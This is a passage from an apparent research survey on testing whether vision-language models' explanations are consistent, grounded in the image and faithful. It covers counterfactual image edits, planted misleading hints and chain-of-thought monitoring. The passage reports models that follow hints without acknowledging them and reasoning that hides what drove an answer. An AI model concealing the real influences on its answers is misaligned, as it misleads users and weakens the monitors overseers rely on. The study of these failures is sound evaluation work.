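Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, sampled ten responses per question from LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B and measured how often the responses agreed. Agreement correlated with correctness (R = 0.429), accounting for about 18% of the variation. On questions about whether an object is present, a randomly chosen right answer had a 78% to 81% chance of showing higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one (AUROC 0.78 to 0.81, where 0.5 means no information).

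The shape of the model's attention over the image was almost uncorrelated with whether its answer was correct. Across 3,090 questions, correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of separate attention clusters and −0.012 with the spread of attention. For one photograph of a dog in a red collar, PaliGemma's attention was tightly focused, but the model answered that the dog had no collar. Attention still affects the answers, since hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 8.2 points. Attention maps also contain some useful information, as a classifier trained on LLaVA's full maps reached an AUROC of 0.725. The weak correlations are therefore evidence against judging an answer by how focused its heatmap looks, but not against every use of attention.

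Classifiers trained on the models' internal states did better than agreement for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL (0.956 and 0.971) but worse for PaliGemma (0.738). The classifiers need labelled examples and access to those internal states. Sampling needs neither, but it takes ten times as much computation. All three models are several generations old, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

Answers that agree can still be wrong. When all ten samples agreed, 9.2% of answers were wrong. In MM-R3, BLIP-2's wrong guesses about masked objects agreed with one another 78% of the time. Resampling and rewording reveal errors that vary, but not errors that stay the same, such as saying that every skier is wearing goggles. Detecting those requires a known correct answer or an input for which the answer should change.

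### Comparing two explanations

Suppose a model answers "yes" twice when asked whether a skier has goggles, with these explanations:

- "The goggles are over the skier's eyes and not on the helmet."
- "The goggles are on the helmet and not over the skier's eyes."

The two explanations contradict each other but contain exactly the same words, so they score 1, the maximum, on a common measure of word overlap. The measure divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number found in either. "Both eyes sit behind a tinted lens" means nearly the same as the first explanation but shares only "eyes" with it, so it scores 1/16, or about 0.06.

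MM-R3 uses embedding similarity, which compares vectors that represent meaning and so can recognise a paraphrase. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) uses a related measure, BERTScore, on reasoning from repeated runs. But texts about the same things tend to get similar vectors, and Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* that this can happen even when their claims contradict each other. Repeated phrases also raise the score, so Chou and colleagues had to delete words such as "masked region" before comparing responses. Compatible descriptions can also score too low. "Person" and "baseball player" have a similarity of 0.54, below the 0.7 threshold, although both can describe the same figure.

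An entailment model estimates whether one statement follows from another. Shukla and colleagues, who work on mathematical reasoning in text, split each explanation into claims and score a pair of claims c and c′ in both directions:

agreement(c, c′) = ½ [p(c implies c′) + p(c′ implies c)]

The two goggles explanations should score near 0, which is appropriate. But "the goggles are over the eyes" and "a strap runs around the head" should also score near 0, because neither implies the other, even though they are compatible. Treating a missing step as disagreement makes sense for a proof, but descriptions of a photograph can mention different evidence and all be correct. Shukla and colleagues have not yet reported results for their score.

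Measuring contradiction separately solves this problem. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025) subtracts a contradiction score from the entailment score, so conflicting statements score below zero and unrelated ones score near zero. The paper also tests a language model as a judge, and the two methods ranked the systems differently. The entailment model compared two statements at a time, while the judge compared each statement with a whole explanation and gave more stable results. For VLMs, a judge could label each pair of explanations as giving the same reason, different but compatible reasons, or incompatible reasons. Its labels would need to be checked against human labels, as with a judge of reasoning-answer consistency.

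### Same answer, incompatible reasons

The two goggles explanations come with the same answer, so comparing only the answers would not show that the explanations disagree. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) distinguishes agreement in answers from agreement in explanations for language models given the same problem in several languages.

A different failure occurs when the model says "yes, a lens covers the eyes" to one wording and "no, the eyes are bare" to another. Each explanation fits its answer, so both responses pass a test of reasoning-answer consistency. The explanations conflict because the answers do, so also recording a failure of explanation would count one error twice. Shukla and colleagues avoid this by comparing only explanations that lead to the most common answer. If 80 of 100 question pairs get matching answers, and 60 of those 80 come with compatible reasons, an evaluator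 should report 80% agreement on answers and 75% agreement on reasons among them, because the combined figure of 60% doesn't show whether the answers or the reasons disagreed.

MM-R3's rephrasing task, ConVBench, and Quan and colleagues' tests score only answers, so they don't measure whether explanations agree. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025) examines explanations, but it uses edits chosen to make those explanations conflict.

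Comparing explanations can also reveal contradictions when the questions are not equivalent. In an example from *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2019), a model answers that an image contains an animal "because there is a dog in the image", and then that it contains no husky "because there is no dog in the image". Both answers are right if the dog is a poodle, but the reasons cannot both be true. Both explanations may still be faithful, because the model may have detected the dog when answering the first question and missed it when answering the second.

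## Is the cited evidence in the image, and does it matter to the answer?

A consistent explanation can still be false, so an evaluator also has to check it against the image. The evaluator can then alter the cited evidence in the image and ask the question again to test whether the answer depended on that evidence.

### Checking an explanation claim by claim

He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, use GPT-4o in two roles. It first reads an explanation and writes yes-or-no questions about the visual details in it, phrased so that "yes" means the detail is right. Then it looks at the image and answers each question. The Visual Fidelity score is:

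VF = questions answered "yes" / all questions

The result depends largely on what counts as a claim about the image. In the prompt's example, a model explains why a cyclist is wearing a helmet by mentioning a busy street and the danger of head injuries. "Is the street in the image busy with traffic?" is a good question because anyone can check it by looking, but asking whether the rider worries about head injuries is not, since no photograph could settle it. The prompt also rules out questions about absence, so a false claim that something is missing may go unchecked.

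In one case, LLaVA-1.5 had to choose a word for a surface and picked "empty", but the reference answer was "crowded". The model explained that a black cat in front of a computer screen was the only object there, and this explanation scored 0.50. Scores are often this coarse. In an audit of 100 explanations, GPT-4o wrote 210 questions, about two per explanation, and two questions can only give a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

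The three experts in the audit found that 95.2% of the questions were properly grounded and 95.0% of GPT-4o's answers were correct. Agreement on whole explanations was weaker, with a kappa of about 0.5 between the score and each of two experts, and 0.68 between those two experts. Part of that gap probably arose because the experts failed an explanation for a single wrong detail, while under the score it passed if half the details were right.

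Splitting a text into claims can also lose meaning. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ChartFI*, compared four ways of checking 16 model-written chart descriptions, which contained 938 points to verify. Showing a VLM the chart and the whole description worked best, with an F1 score (a balance of misses and false alarms) of 0.91. A lower-scoring method extracted separate facts and tested them with generated code. The extraction sometimes reduced "significantly increase" to "increases", which hid any error about the size of the change. An evaluator who wants a verdict on each claim should therefore also show the judge the original wording.

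Only some steps in a chain of thought describe the image, so *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to sort the steps into perception and reasoning, and checks only the perception steps. Its "Unfaithful Perception Rate" is the share of perception steps that are false, so it measures accuracy rather than faithfulness in the strict sense. For ThinkLite-VL-7B, the rate was 8.4% on the MMVP benchmark, 13.4% on MMEvalPro and 22.0% on HallusionBench. Accurate descriptions don't guarantee correct answers, since the model's answers were least accurate on MMVP (35.0%), where its descriptions were most accurate.

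The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, produced counts of perception steps that correlated closely with human annotators' counts (0.93), but its counts of false steps correlated less well (0.69). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels of false steps matched Claude 4 Sonnet's almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 97.8 out of 100, so the two models probably share some mistakes.

### Do the scores help people who cannot see the image?

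A blind person who asks a VLM about a photograph has to judge the answer without seeing the evidence. He et al. simulated this by showing online participants a question, LLaVA-1.5's answer and its explanation, but not the image. In each condition, 30 people made 300 judgements about 100 questions, half of which the model had answered wrongly. These are the results for A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge.

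| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| Explanation and a random score | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Explanation and Visual Fidelity as a number | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Explanation and Visual Fidelity in words | 45.3% | 11.3% |
| Explanation and Visual Fidelity × Contrastiveness | 45.3% | 8.7% |

Contrastiveness measures how strongly an explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the other options. It is meant to catch explanations that omit the decisive detail. For example, LLaVA-1.5's explanation for its answer that a photograph showed noon mentioned a clock on a building but not the time on it.

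The paper's main result, a fall of 15.4 percentage points in the acceptance of wrong answers, came from the product of the two scores. Showing Visual Fidelity as a number reduced acceptance by only 2 points, which could easily be chance with 150 judgements of wrong answers per condition. Even a random score reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than Visual Fidelity did, but it also made people reject more right answers, so their overall accuracy barely changed (59.9% against 59.1%).

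Describing Visual Fidelity in words prevented false acceptance as well as showing the product did. Participants in this condition read up to two claims that GPT-4o had confirmed and up to two that it had not. On VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about their own photographs, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 44.7% with the number and to 42.0% with the words. Telling users which claims failed is therefore the better design. Whether it helps blind users is still unknown, and He and colleagues call for tests with them.

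### Correct answers with unsupported claims

*Beyond Answer Correctness* (Dahiya and Saini, ICML 2026 workshop) examines a VLM's explanations on 200 chart questions from the ChartQA-Pro benchmark. The model's answers were almost all correct, but 87.1% of the correct responses contained claims that the chart did not support. After Dahiya and Saini trained the model, first to handle charts competently and then to keep its claims to the evidence, the rate fell to 35.7%.

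A rate per response depends heavily on how much the model writes. If a response makes n claims and each has the same independent chance e of being unsupported, then:

share of responses with an unsupported claim = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If errors are independent, a model that makes five claims per response and gets a third of them wrong would have at least one error in about 87% of its responses. A model that makes forty claims and gets 5% wrong would have the same result, although it is fairly careful and the first is unreliable. *ChartFI* (Wang et al.) found about 5% of claims wrong for GPT-5.4 and 27% for Llama 4 Scout. A model could also lower the share of responses with errors by writing shorter explanations. An evaluator should therefore report the number of claims per response and the share of claims that fail, as well as the share of responses affected.

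An unsupported claim can be true. If a model explains a dip in sales by a recession, it may be right even though nothing in the chart shows the cause. The claim is still a problem for a user who wants to know what the chart shows, because it appears to come from the chart.

### Editing the cited evidence

The model that says "yes" whenever it is asked if a skier is wearing goggles can describe a real strap and pass every check so far. Removing the goggles from the photograph would reveal the problem, because the model would still answer "yes". Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) automate this kind of test in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*.

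One photograph shows a rugby ball on a tee. The evaluator asks "What sport is this?" and the VLM answers "Rugby". In the same conversation, the evaluator asks the VLM to explain its answer in five or six sentences, using the most important visual feature. The VLM cites the oval ball.

A language model then reads the explanation, extracts the feature that supposedly led to the answer, and writes an instruction for an image editor. Here the instruction is to replace the oval ball with a round soccer ball and leave the rest unchanged. The editor repaints that part of the image, a technique called inpainting. The evaluator shows the VLM the new image and repeats both requests. The VLM again answers "Rugby" and cites an oval ball.

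Finally, a language model acting as judge gives two marks, each 0 or 1. The Prediction Change Score (PCS) is 1 if the new answer is consistent with the edit. The NLE Concept Consistency score (NCC, where NLE stands for natural language explanation) is 1 if the new explanation reflects the edit. The Counterfactual Consistency Score for concept i is their product, and the score for an explanation with k concepts is the average:

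CCSᵢ = PCSᵢ × NCCᵢ

CCS = (CCS₁ + … + CCSₖ) / k

The rugby response scored 0. In a street scene, the editor replaced 1950s cars with 1990s ones. The VLM changed its estimate of the decade to match and cited a 1990s car, so this response scored 1.

Ding and colleagues ran the test on 120 image-question pairs from OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. They chose pairs likely to prompt descriptive explanations. They made one edit per pair, so the CCS in this table is the share of pairs on which the answer and the explanation both passed.

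| Model | PCS | NCC | CCS (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.599 | 0.503 | 0.435 ± 0.116 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.504 ± 0.092 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.556 ± 0.040 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.559 ± 0.036 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.674 ± 0.042 |

The three scores imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on both the answer and the explanation for about 22% of items, on the explanation alone for 4%, and on the answer alone for 7%. So in most failures, the model responded as if nothing had changed. The answer-only failures are more suggestive of an unfaithful explanation, because the model described the altered feature but still gave an answer that the judge thought the edit had ruled out.

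### How the edit test can mislead

The verdict on the rugby answer is debatable. A ball on a tee still suggests rugby, whatever its shape, so a sensible viewer might not change the answer. The 2025 judge's prompt treats an unchanged answer as a sign of failure. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) correct this in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, removing the headlights need not change the answer, but the new explanation must stop citing them. By this rule, the rugby model's answer might pass, but its explanation would still fail because it cites an oval ball that is no longer there.

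The revised test has 300 items from OK-VQA, driving scenes and questions about three-dimensional layout. Overall scores ranged from 0.44 for Gemma3-27B to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. After a single image edit, all six models scored lower on explanations than on answers (0.61 versus 0.71 for Gemini), so some acceptable answers came with reasons that no longer matched the image. The test also allows a second edit on top of the first, which removes some of the redundant evidence.

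The same failure can have different causes. In another example, the editor replaced a racket's strings with a solid surface, but the model kept its answer and still described strings. Ding and colleagues suggest that it either misunderstood the image or relied on prior expectations. If it mistook the surface for strings and used them to identify the racket, its explanation was wrong about the image but could still be faithful. Asking the model separately whether the racket has strings would help to distinguish these causes.

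Edits can change more than the cited feature. The 2025 instructions require that only one element change, yet one of their examples turns a male firefighter into a woman and swaps the hose for a cello. Another replaces a doctor's stethoscope with headphones but also rules out anything that suggests a hospital or clinic. If the VLM then stops answering "doctor", the missing stethoscope may not be the reason.

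The 2026 version checks where the image changed. One model finds the target object, another outlines it, and a program compares the original and edited images pixel by pixel. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside did. The second limit is generous, because an edit could change more than a quarter of the background and still pass. Ding and colleagues retry a failed edit once and drop the item if it fails again, which may bias the results towards features that are easy to repaint.

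Repainting can also leave odd textures or lighting, and a model might react to those instead of the missing feature. A useful control would be to edit something of similar size that the explanation doesn't mention, as erasure tests do with a random region. If the answer changes as often as it does when the cited feature is edited, that feature had no special importance.

Charts can be edited without inpainting, because a program can redraw them. *Chartographer* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) converts a chart into code, checks the reconstruction, changes the data and computes the new correct answer. VLMs often failed on the new chart after answering correctly about the original. The method tests whether a model's answers change with the image, and an evaluator could extend it to explanations by changing only the bars or lines that the model cites.

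The judge is another source of error. In the 2025 test it was given the edit instruction and the VLM's responses but not the edited image. If the image editor had left the ball oval, a VLM that correctly reported an oval ball would have scored 0. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Qwen3-235B as judge lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 0.674 to 0.555, while changing the image editor shifted the score by at most 0.03. In the 2026 test, using GPT-5.2 instead of Qwen3-235B lowered the score by 0.06 or 0.08, depending on the editor. In both versions the same language model also chooses the features to edit, so its verdicts may account for only part of the difference, but scores from different judges are still not comparable.

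Passing the test also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Ding and colleagues say it means only that the test found no inconsistency. An edit can test only what the explanation mentions, so finding an influence the model left out requires a different method, such as planting a misleading hint.

### Testing a rule the model has stated

Some explanations state a general rule, which makes a prediction about every image it covers. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, asked five VLMs what percentage of an object's pixels must be a certain colour for the object to count as that colour. They also asked the models to name the colour of objects in line drawings that a program had partly coloured in. If a model's stated threshold is X% and the program has coloured Y% of the object, the model follows its rule by naming the colour when Y ≥ X and saying "white"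 when Y < X. Checking this requires no inpainting and no judge to decide what the answer should have been.

The drawings show objects in their usual colours, objects in unusual colours, and plain shapes. In one response, GPT-5-mini set a threshold of 50%, described an apple as "predominantly white" and answered "red". The paper reports that this model broke its rule in nearly 60% of cases on objects with strong colour associations. That figure seems to describe the worst levels of colouring, since the model's average error across all levels was 25% for objects in their usual colours. On the same average, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 9%, and Qwen3.5-9B did worst, at 33%. All five models had smaller errors on plain shapes.

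The models' stated rules were unstable and often fitted to the image. Shown an apple that was 10% red, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a threshold of 30% under two prompts, yet called the apple red both times. When asked for the colour first, it said "white" and then justified this with a threshold of 75%. Across the five models, stated thresholds tended to rise with the amount of colour in the image, except when the models had to state the rule before seeing an image.

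Misjudging how much of an image is coloured explains only some of the violations. When Nemitz and colleagues asked for the percentage of coloured pixels, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini came close to the true values. The other three models tended to overestimate, which could lead them to name a colour too early even when applying their rule.

The human results are less clear-cut than the paper's subtitle, which says that humans follow their rules and VLMs don't. Of the 173 participants who did the same task, those who stated a threshold beforehand named 60% on average but switched to the colour at about 33%. At intermediate levels of colouring, only about 30% of human responses matched the stated rule. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to people's known tendency to overestimate coverage, by 10% to 20% in earlier studies. That seems too small to explain the whole gap, and they did not ask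 their own participants to estimate coverage. People's responses were over 80% consistent with thresholds inferred from their behaviour, but this is a much easier test to pass.

The difference between kinds of drawing is stronger evidence. People followed their stated rules about equally well for shapes and for objects in their usual colours. The models followed theirs 5 to 32 percentage points less often for the objects than for the shapes, even after Nemitz and colleagues allowed for the objects' denser outlines. Four of the five models also named a colour for 15% to 25% of the objects that had no colour in them. The usual colours of objects such as apples were affecting the models' answers, but their stated rules didn't mention this.

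## Misleading hints: does the model follow them, and does it say so?

An evaluator can use a planted-hint test to find influences that a model's explanation leaves out. The evaluator asks the same question about the same image with and without a hint that favours a wrong option, then records whether the answer follows the hint and whether the explanation mentions it.

### Four outcomes and three rates

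In the skier example, a prompt that falsely says the skier forgot the goggles can lead to four kinds of response.

| | Explanation names the hint | Explanation omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the hint | Acknowledged error: "You said the goggles were forgotten, so no" | Silent failure: "The eyes are uncovered, so no" |
| Answer resists the hint | Acknowledged resistance: "You said they were forgotten, but I see a strap, so yes" | Unacknowledged resistance: "A lens covers the eyes, so yes" |

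Rahimiakbar and colleagues define three rates, each as a share of all the items tested. The targeted-error rate is the share of answers that pick the wrong option the hint favours. The acknowledgement rate is the share of explanations that refer to the hint, even if only to reject it. The silent-failure rate is the share of responses that are silent failures. The first and last are related by:

silent-failure rate = targeted-error rate × (1 − share of targeted errors that name the hint)

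If 40 of 100 answers follow the hint and 30 of those 40 explanations mention it, the silent-failure rate is 0.40 × (1 − 0.75), or 10%. The rate can fall because the model follows fewer hints or because its explanations mention more of the hints it follows, but only the first change makes the answers more accurate.

A model may also choose the hinted option for reasons of its own. Rahimiakbar and colleagues therefore count only questions that the model answered correctly without a hint. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, also sample ten responses with the hint and ten without, and calculate:

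total effect = P(hinted answer | hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint)

If a model picks the hinted option in two of ten responses without the hint and seven of ten with it, the total effect is 0.5. About two of the seven answers may have been the same without the hint, so an explanation that doesn't mention it does not necessarily leave out something that affected the answer.

### Hints in the text and in the image

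Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared hints in the text with hints in the image. They used 100 questions about which of two objects, each marked with a coloured box, is closer to the camera. In the text, they added a sentence suggesting an answer, put asterisks around an option or swapped the order of the options. In the image, they overlaid a written hint, thickened one of the boxes or swapped the objects' left-right positions. Each hint came in two versions, one favouring the right answer and one the wrong answer. If a model answered correctly with the first version and incorrectly with the second, the hint had probably influenced its answer. GPT-4.1 labelled each explanation by whether it relied on the hint, mentioned but discarded it, or didn't mention it.

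Of the 12 VLMs, the four that the paper classes as trained with reinforcement learning (QVQ-72B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini) named the cues far more often than the other eight, whose rate was effectively zero. Even these four named image cues less often than text cues, and they hardly ever mentioned box thickness or position. o4-mini may have named some cues that were left out of the record, because OpenAI provides only a summary of its reasoning.

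Image cues in this test were often subtler than written ones. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested the effect of location alone by moving the same written hints from the prompt into the image, using maths problems that appeared entirely inside the image. For most hints, the move changed neither their influence nor how well a monitoring model could detect that influence from the reasoning. Subtlety therefore probably explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models mentioned even a written hint less often when it was in the image.

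Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested cues that were already in the datasets. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so the background is a useful but unreliable clue. Depending on the model, 41% to 94% of explanations mentioned using it. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, blond hair is more common among women, but no model mentioned using gender to judge hair colour in more than 1% of its explanations. The paper suggests that models mention cues that seem reasonable to use. However, gender also had a smaller effect, so there was less to report. Most models were 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate when gender matched the usual pattern, compared with 7 to 64 points for the birds' backgrounds.

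When a model follows a cue without mentioning it, its reasoning sometimes contradicts its answer. In one such response, the model described a refrigerator as looking smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Checking whether the reasoning supports the answer would catch this reversal. Such reversals were more common when the cue favoured the wrong answer, but they were rarer with image cues, which models were also least likely to mention.

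Longer reasoning can also hide what influenced an answer. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues gave a monitoring model the reasoning and asked it one of two questions: whether a hint had influenced the reasoning, or whether the model had relied mainly on the text or the image. Reasoning-trained models mentioned hints more often, which made the first question easier for the monitor. The second was harder because these models' long, fluent reasoning seemed based on the image even when the answer followed the text. Outside a test, a monitor usually has to answer the second question, because nobody knows which hint to look for.

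### Fewer silent failures, more errors

Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested whether models that name hints more often also resist them better. Their main comparison uses synthetic scenes of coloured polygons. Without hints, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the right colour in 50 of 100 scenes. For those 50 scenes, the researchers first added image marks favouring a wrong option, then text favouring the same one.

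| Response | Image marks only | Image marks and text |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, named a hint | 4 | 43 |
| Followed, named no hint | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted, named a hint | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted, named no hint | 3 | 1 |

Targeted errors rose from 44 (88%) to 49 (98%), so the model followed the hint on all but one question. Silent failures fell from 40 (80%) to 6 (12%), and this measure alone would make the model seem greatly improved.

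The rise in errors is less certain than the fall in silent failures. The 95% confidence interval is 2 to 18 percentage points for the rise and 56 to 80 points for the fall. Rahimiakbar and colleagues chose this comparison as their main one after the fact, and the interval for the rise in errors includes zero once they adjust for all 24 comparisons in the analysis. The argument depends only on the weaker finding that silent failures fell sharply and errors did not fall.

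The fall in silence applies only to the text hint. Of the 49 explanations given with targeted errors when both hints were present, 35 mentioned only the text, three only the image marks, five both and six neither. The image marks went unmentioned in 41 of these 49 errors, compared with 40 of 44 when they were the only hint. The model may not have noticed the marks, or it may have used them without saying so, and these counts can't distinguish the two. An evaluator who plants two hints should record separately whether the model acknowledges each one.

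The labels behind these counts seem reliable. In an audit of 100 responses, the judge model matched the final human labels in 112 of 113 judgements. The two human annotators initially agreed on 86% of judgements about image marks and 91% of those about text.

Results varied across models and tasks. In the table, the first number in each pair is for image marks alone and the second is for both hints. The photographs are COCO images with recoloured objects.

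| Task and model | Scenes | Targeted errors | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 → 49 | 40 → 6 |
| Polygons, Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 → 24 | 2 → 0 |
| Polygons, InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 → 33 | 4 → 0 |
| Polygons, Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 → 16 | 7 → 11 |
| Photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19 → 57 | 19 → 49 or 50 |
| Photographs, Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 2 |
| Photographs, InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12 → 27 | 12 → 14 |
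| Photographs, Gemma3-4B | 26 | 8 → 24 | 7 → 23 |

Targeted errors rose in all eight rows. Silent failures fell for only three models on polygons and rose for every model on photographs. Each row includes only scenes that the model answered correctly without hints, so the models faced different sets of questions and the table isn't a ranking of them.

Qwen3.5-9B is the clearest example of why acknowledging a hint is a poor measure of resisting it. With both hints present, it named a hint in all 48 polygon scenes, but it followed the hints in 24 of them and resisted in the other 24. In 11 of the 12 combinations of task and hint that Rahimiakbar and colleagues analysed, responses that named a hint were less likely to resist it than responses that did not name it. This pattern is fragile, since leaving out a single model can reverse the direction in six of the 12.

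Warning Qwen2.5-VL-7B that the hint might be wrong made little difference to its answers. When the hint was attributed to an earlier annotator and described as possibly incorrect, targeted errors stayed at 43 of 49 scenes, although silent failures fell from 39 to 5.

On some tasks, smaller commercial models also followed hints without saying so. GPT-6 Luna followed none of the paired hints on 48 photographs. On polygons, it followed 12 of 34 and did not mention the hint in half of those cases. On two-option questions about art style and visual similarity, it followed 19 of 22 and mentioned none of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed 20 of 42 on polygons and mentioned a hint every time. These runs used different protocols from those for the open models and are too small to rank the companies' models.

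### Asking for the evidence first

One possible remedy is to instruct the model to describe the visual evidence and mention any hints. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tried this with both hints present. On 40 polygon scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's silent failures fell from six to none, but its targeted errors stayed at 39. On 65 photographs, its targeted errors rose from 54 to 62, an increase of 12.3 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 21.5). It named a hint in only two of those responses, compared with at least nine under the ordinary prompt.

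Across 12 combinations of model and task, the new prompt increased targeted errors in seven, left them unchanged in two and reduced them in three. Silent failures rose in five, stayed the same in three and fell in four. The prompt combined requests for evidence and acknowledgement, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Even without a misleading hint, a model can also describe the evidence correctly and then disregard it. In *Seeing is not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five VLMs 457 questions such as "What color is the car?" about an image containing several cars. The right response is to list the possibilities or ask which car the user means. Under the ordinary prompt, each model gave a single answer to at least 95.8% of the questions. When told to list the visible candidates first, Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave a single answer to 10% and Mistral Small 3.2 to 85%.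 When the candidates were marked and the models were told to inspect them, judge whether one was unique and then decide, all five gave a single answer to 12% or less. Describing the evidence may therefore help more when the model is also told how to use it, though Dai and colleagues did not test this against misleading hints.

### Wrong captions and wrong opening thoughts

Zhao and colleagues give the model a direct but false claim about the image, for instance that a cat is to the left of a sofa when it is to the right. They put the claim either in a caption before the question or at the start of the model's chain of thought. In a third test, they suppress the model's reasoning by filling the space for it with a remark that this should be the final answer.

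They ran these tests on five open models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning: SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and ViGoRL-Spatial. The questions came from five benchmarks that mostly test counting and spatial relations.

Wrong captions and wrong opening thoughts both reduced accuracy substantially. A caption saying only "This is an image" made little difference and a correct caption raised accuracy, so the content of the added text was responsible. A disclaimer such as "I could be wrong" reduced both the harm from a wrong caption and the benefit of a correct one, so the models were responding to how confident the text sounded and weren't reliably checking it against the image. Offering "I'm not sure" as an extra option usually lowered accuracy slightly.

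Suppressing the reasoning had much less effect. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. The two largest changes were gains of 6.2 percentage points for SpaceR and 5.2 for ViGoRL-Spatial, and all the others were smaller than 2.3 points.

When captions were wrong, most incorrect responses accepted the caption and reasoned consistently from it, while most correct responses ignored it. In one example, the caption falsely stated that an orange cat was lower than a white boat. VLAA-Thinker described the cat on a bench and the boat on the water, and correctly chose the boat as the lower object without mentioning the caption. A test that rewarded only acknowledgement would wrongly penalise this unacknowledged resistance.

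### Why the most resistant open models contradict themselves

Among the five open models, those that best resisted a wrong opening thought also gave the answers least consistent with their stated reasoning. SpaceR, for instance, received an opening thought that wrongly placed some yellow apples at the top of the image. It continued the reasoning and concluded that the apples were at the top, but then correctly answered "bottom right".

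The test itself creates part of this trade-off. The false statement is already in the reasoning, so a model can answer correctly only by retracting it or by contradicting it:

correct answers = answers after a retraction + answers that contradict the reasoning

If a model rarely retracts a false statement planted in its reasoning, it can get more answers right only by contradicting that reasoning more often, so the test itself makes resistant models less consistent. However, the models that best resisted the planted statements were also the least consistent when nothing had been planted, so the test can't be the only cause of their inconsistency.

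Zhao and colleagues call these models "stubborn experts" and argue that when the image already makes the right answer likely, the model gives that answer regardless of its reasoning. To test this explanation, they measured how well the probability of the right answer under the ordinary prompt predicted whether the model would still answer correctly after a wrong opening thought was planted in its reasoning. The AUROC was 0.945 for SpaceR and 0.883 for Video-R1, but only 0.637 for Vision-R1 and 0.611 for VLAA-Thinker, whose answers depended more on the planted reasoning. The small effect of suppressing reasoning fits this explanation, but five models trained from the same base are weak evidence for a general rule.

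SpaceR's resistance also did not carry over to another task. Zhao and colleagues asked it to draw a box around a described object. When its reasoning opened with a thought that put the object on the wrong side of the image, the average overlap with the correct box fell by 80%. Only 45% of its boxes moved in the suggested direction, so the false thought may have done more to disrupt the task in general than to steer the model.

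Retracting a false statement would avoid the trade-off, but a retraction isn't always based on the image. Vision-R1 began with a wrong thought about a boat and some potted plants, but then answered correctly. Its output justified the change with a quoted description attributed to the image, as if from a caption, and suggested that the first part may have been a mistake.

### Why closed models did better

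Zhao and colleagues also tested o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These four models lost less accuracy than the open models under both kinds of false statement, and their answers matched their reasoning more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate and robust. The four models often detected conflicts between the text and the image, and they sometimes corrected the false statement in their reasoning, so their answers could be both correct and consistent with that reasoning.

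The comparison between open and closed models is fair for wrong captions, which every model received in the same way, but less fair for wrong opening thoughts. Zhao and colleagues could write the false text directly into the open models' reasoning, but could only instruct the closed models to begin with it, which is easier to disregard. They also left out closed-model responses that gave no answer. Consistency is hard to compare too, because developers hide the closed models' internal reasoning. A closed model may have written its visible reasoning after choosing an answer, which would make it easier to match the two.

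The paper attributes the difference to shortcomings in how developers train open models. This is plausible, but the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of model size, since the open models have about seven billion parameters and the closed models' sizes are undisclosed.

Noticing a conflict didn't always lead to the right answer. In one case, an image of a cat had a caption describing two cats. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the second as a reflection and correctly answered "one". In another, according to the caption, there were no bananas. The model counted four and pointed out the contradiction, but it treated the caption as a premise of the puzzle and answered "zero". Its explanation acknowledged the hint and was consistent with the wrong answer.

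### Does leaving out a hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

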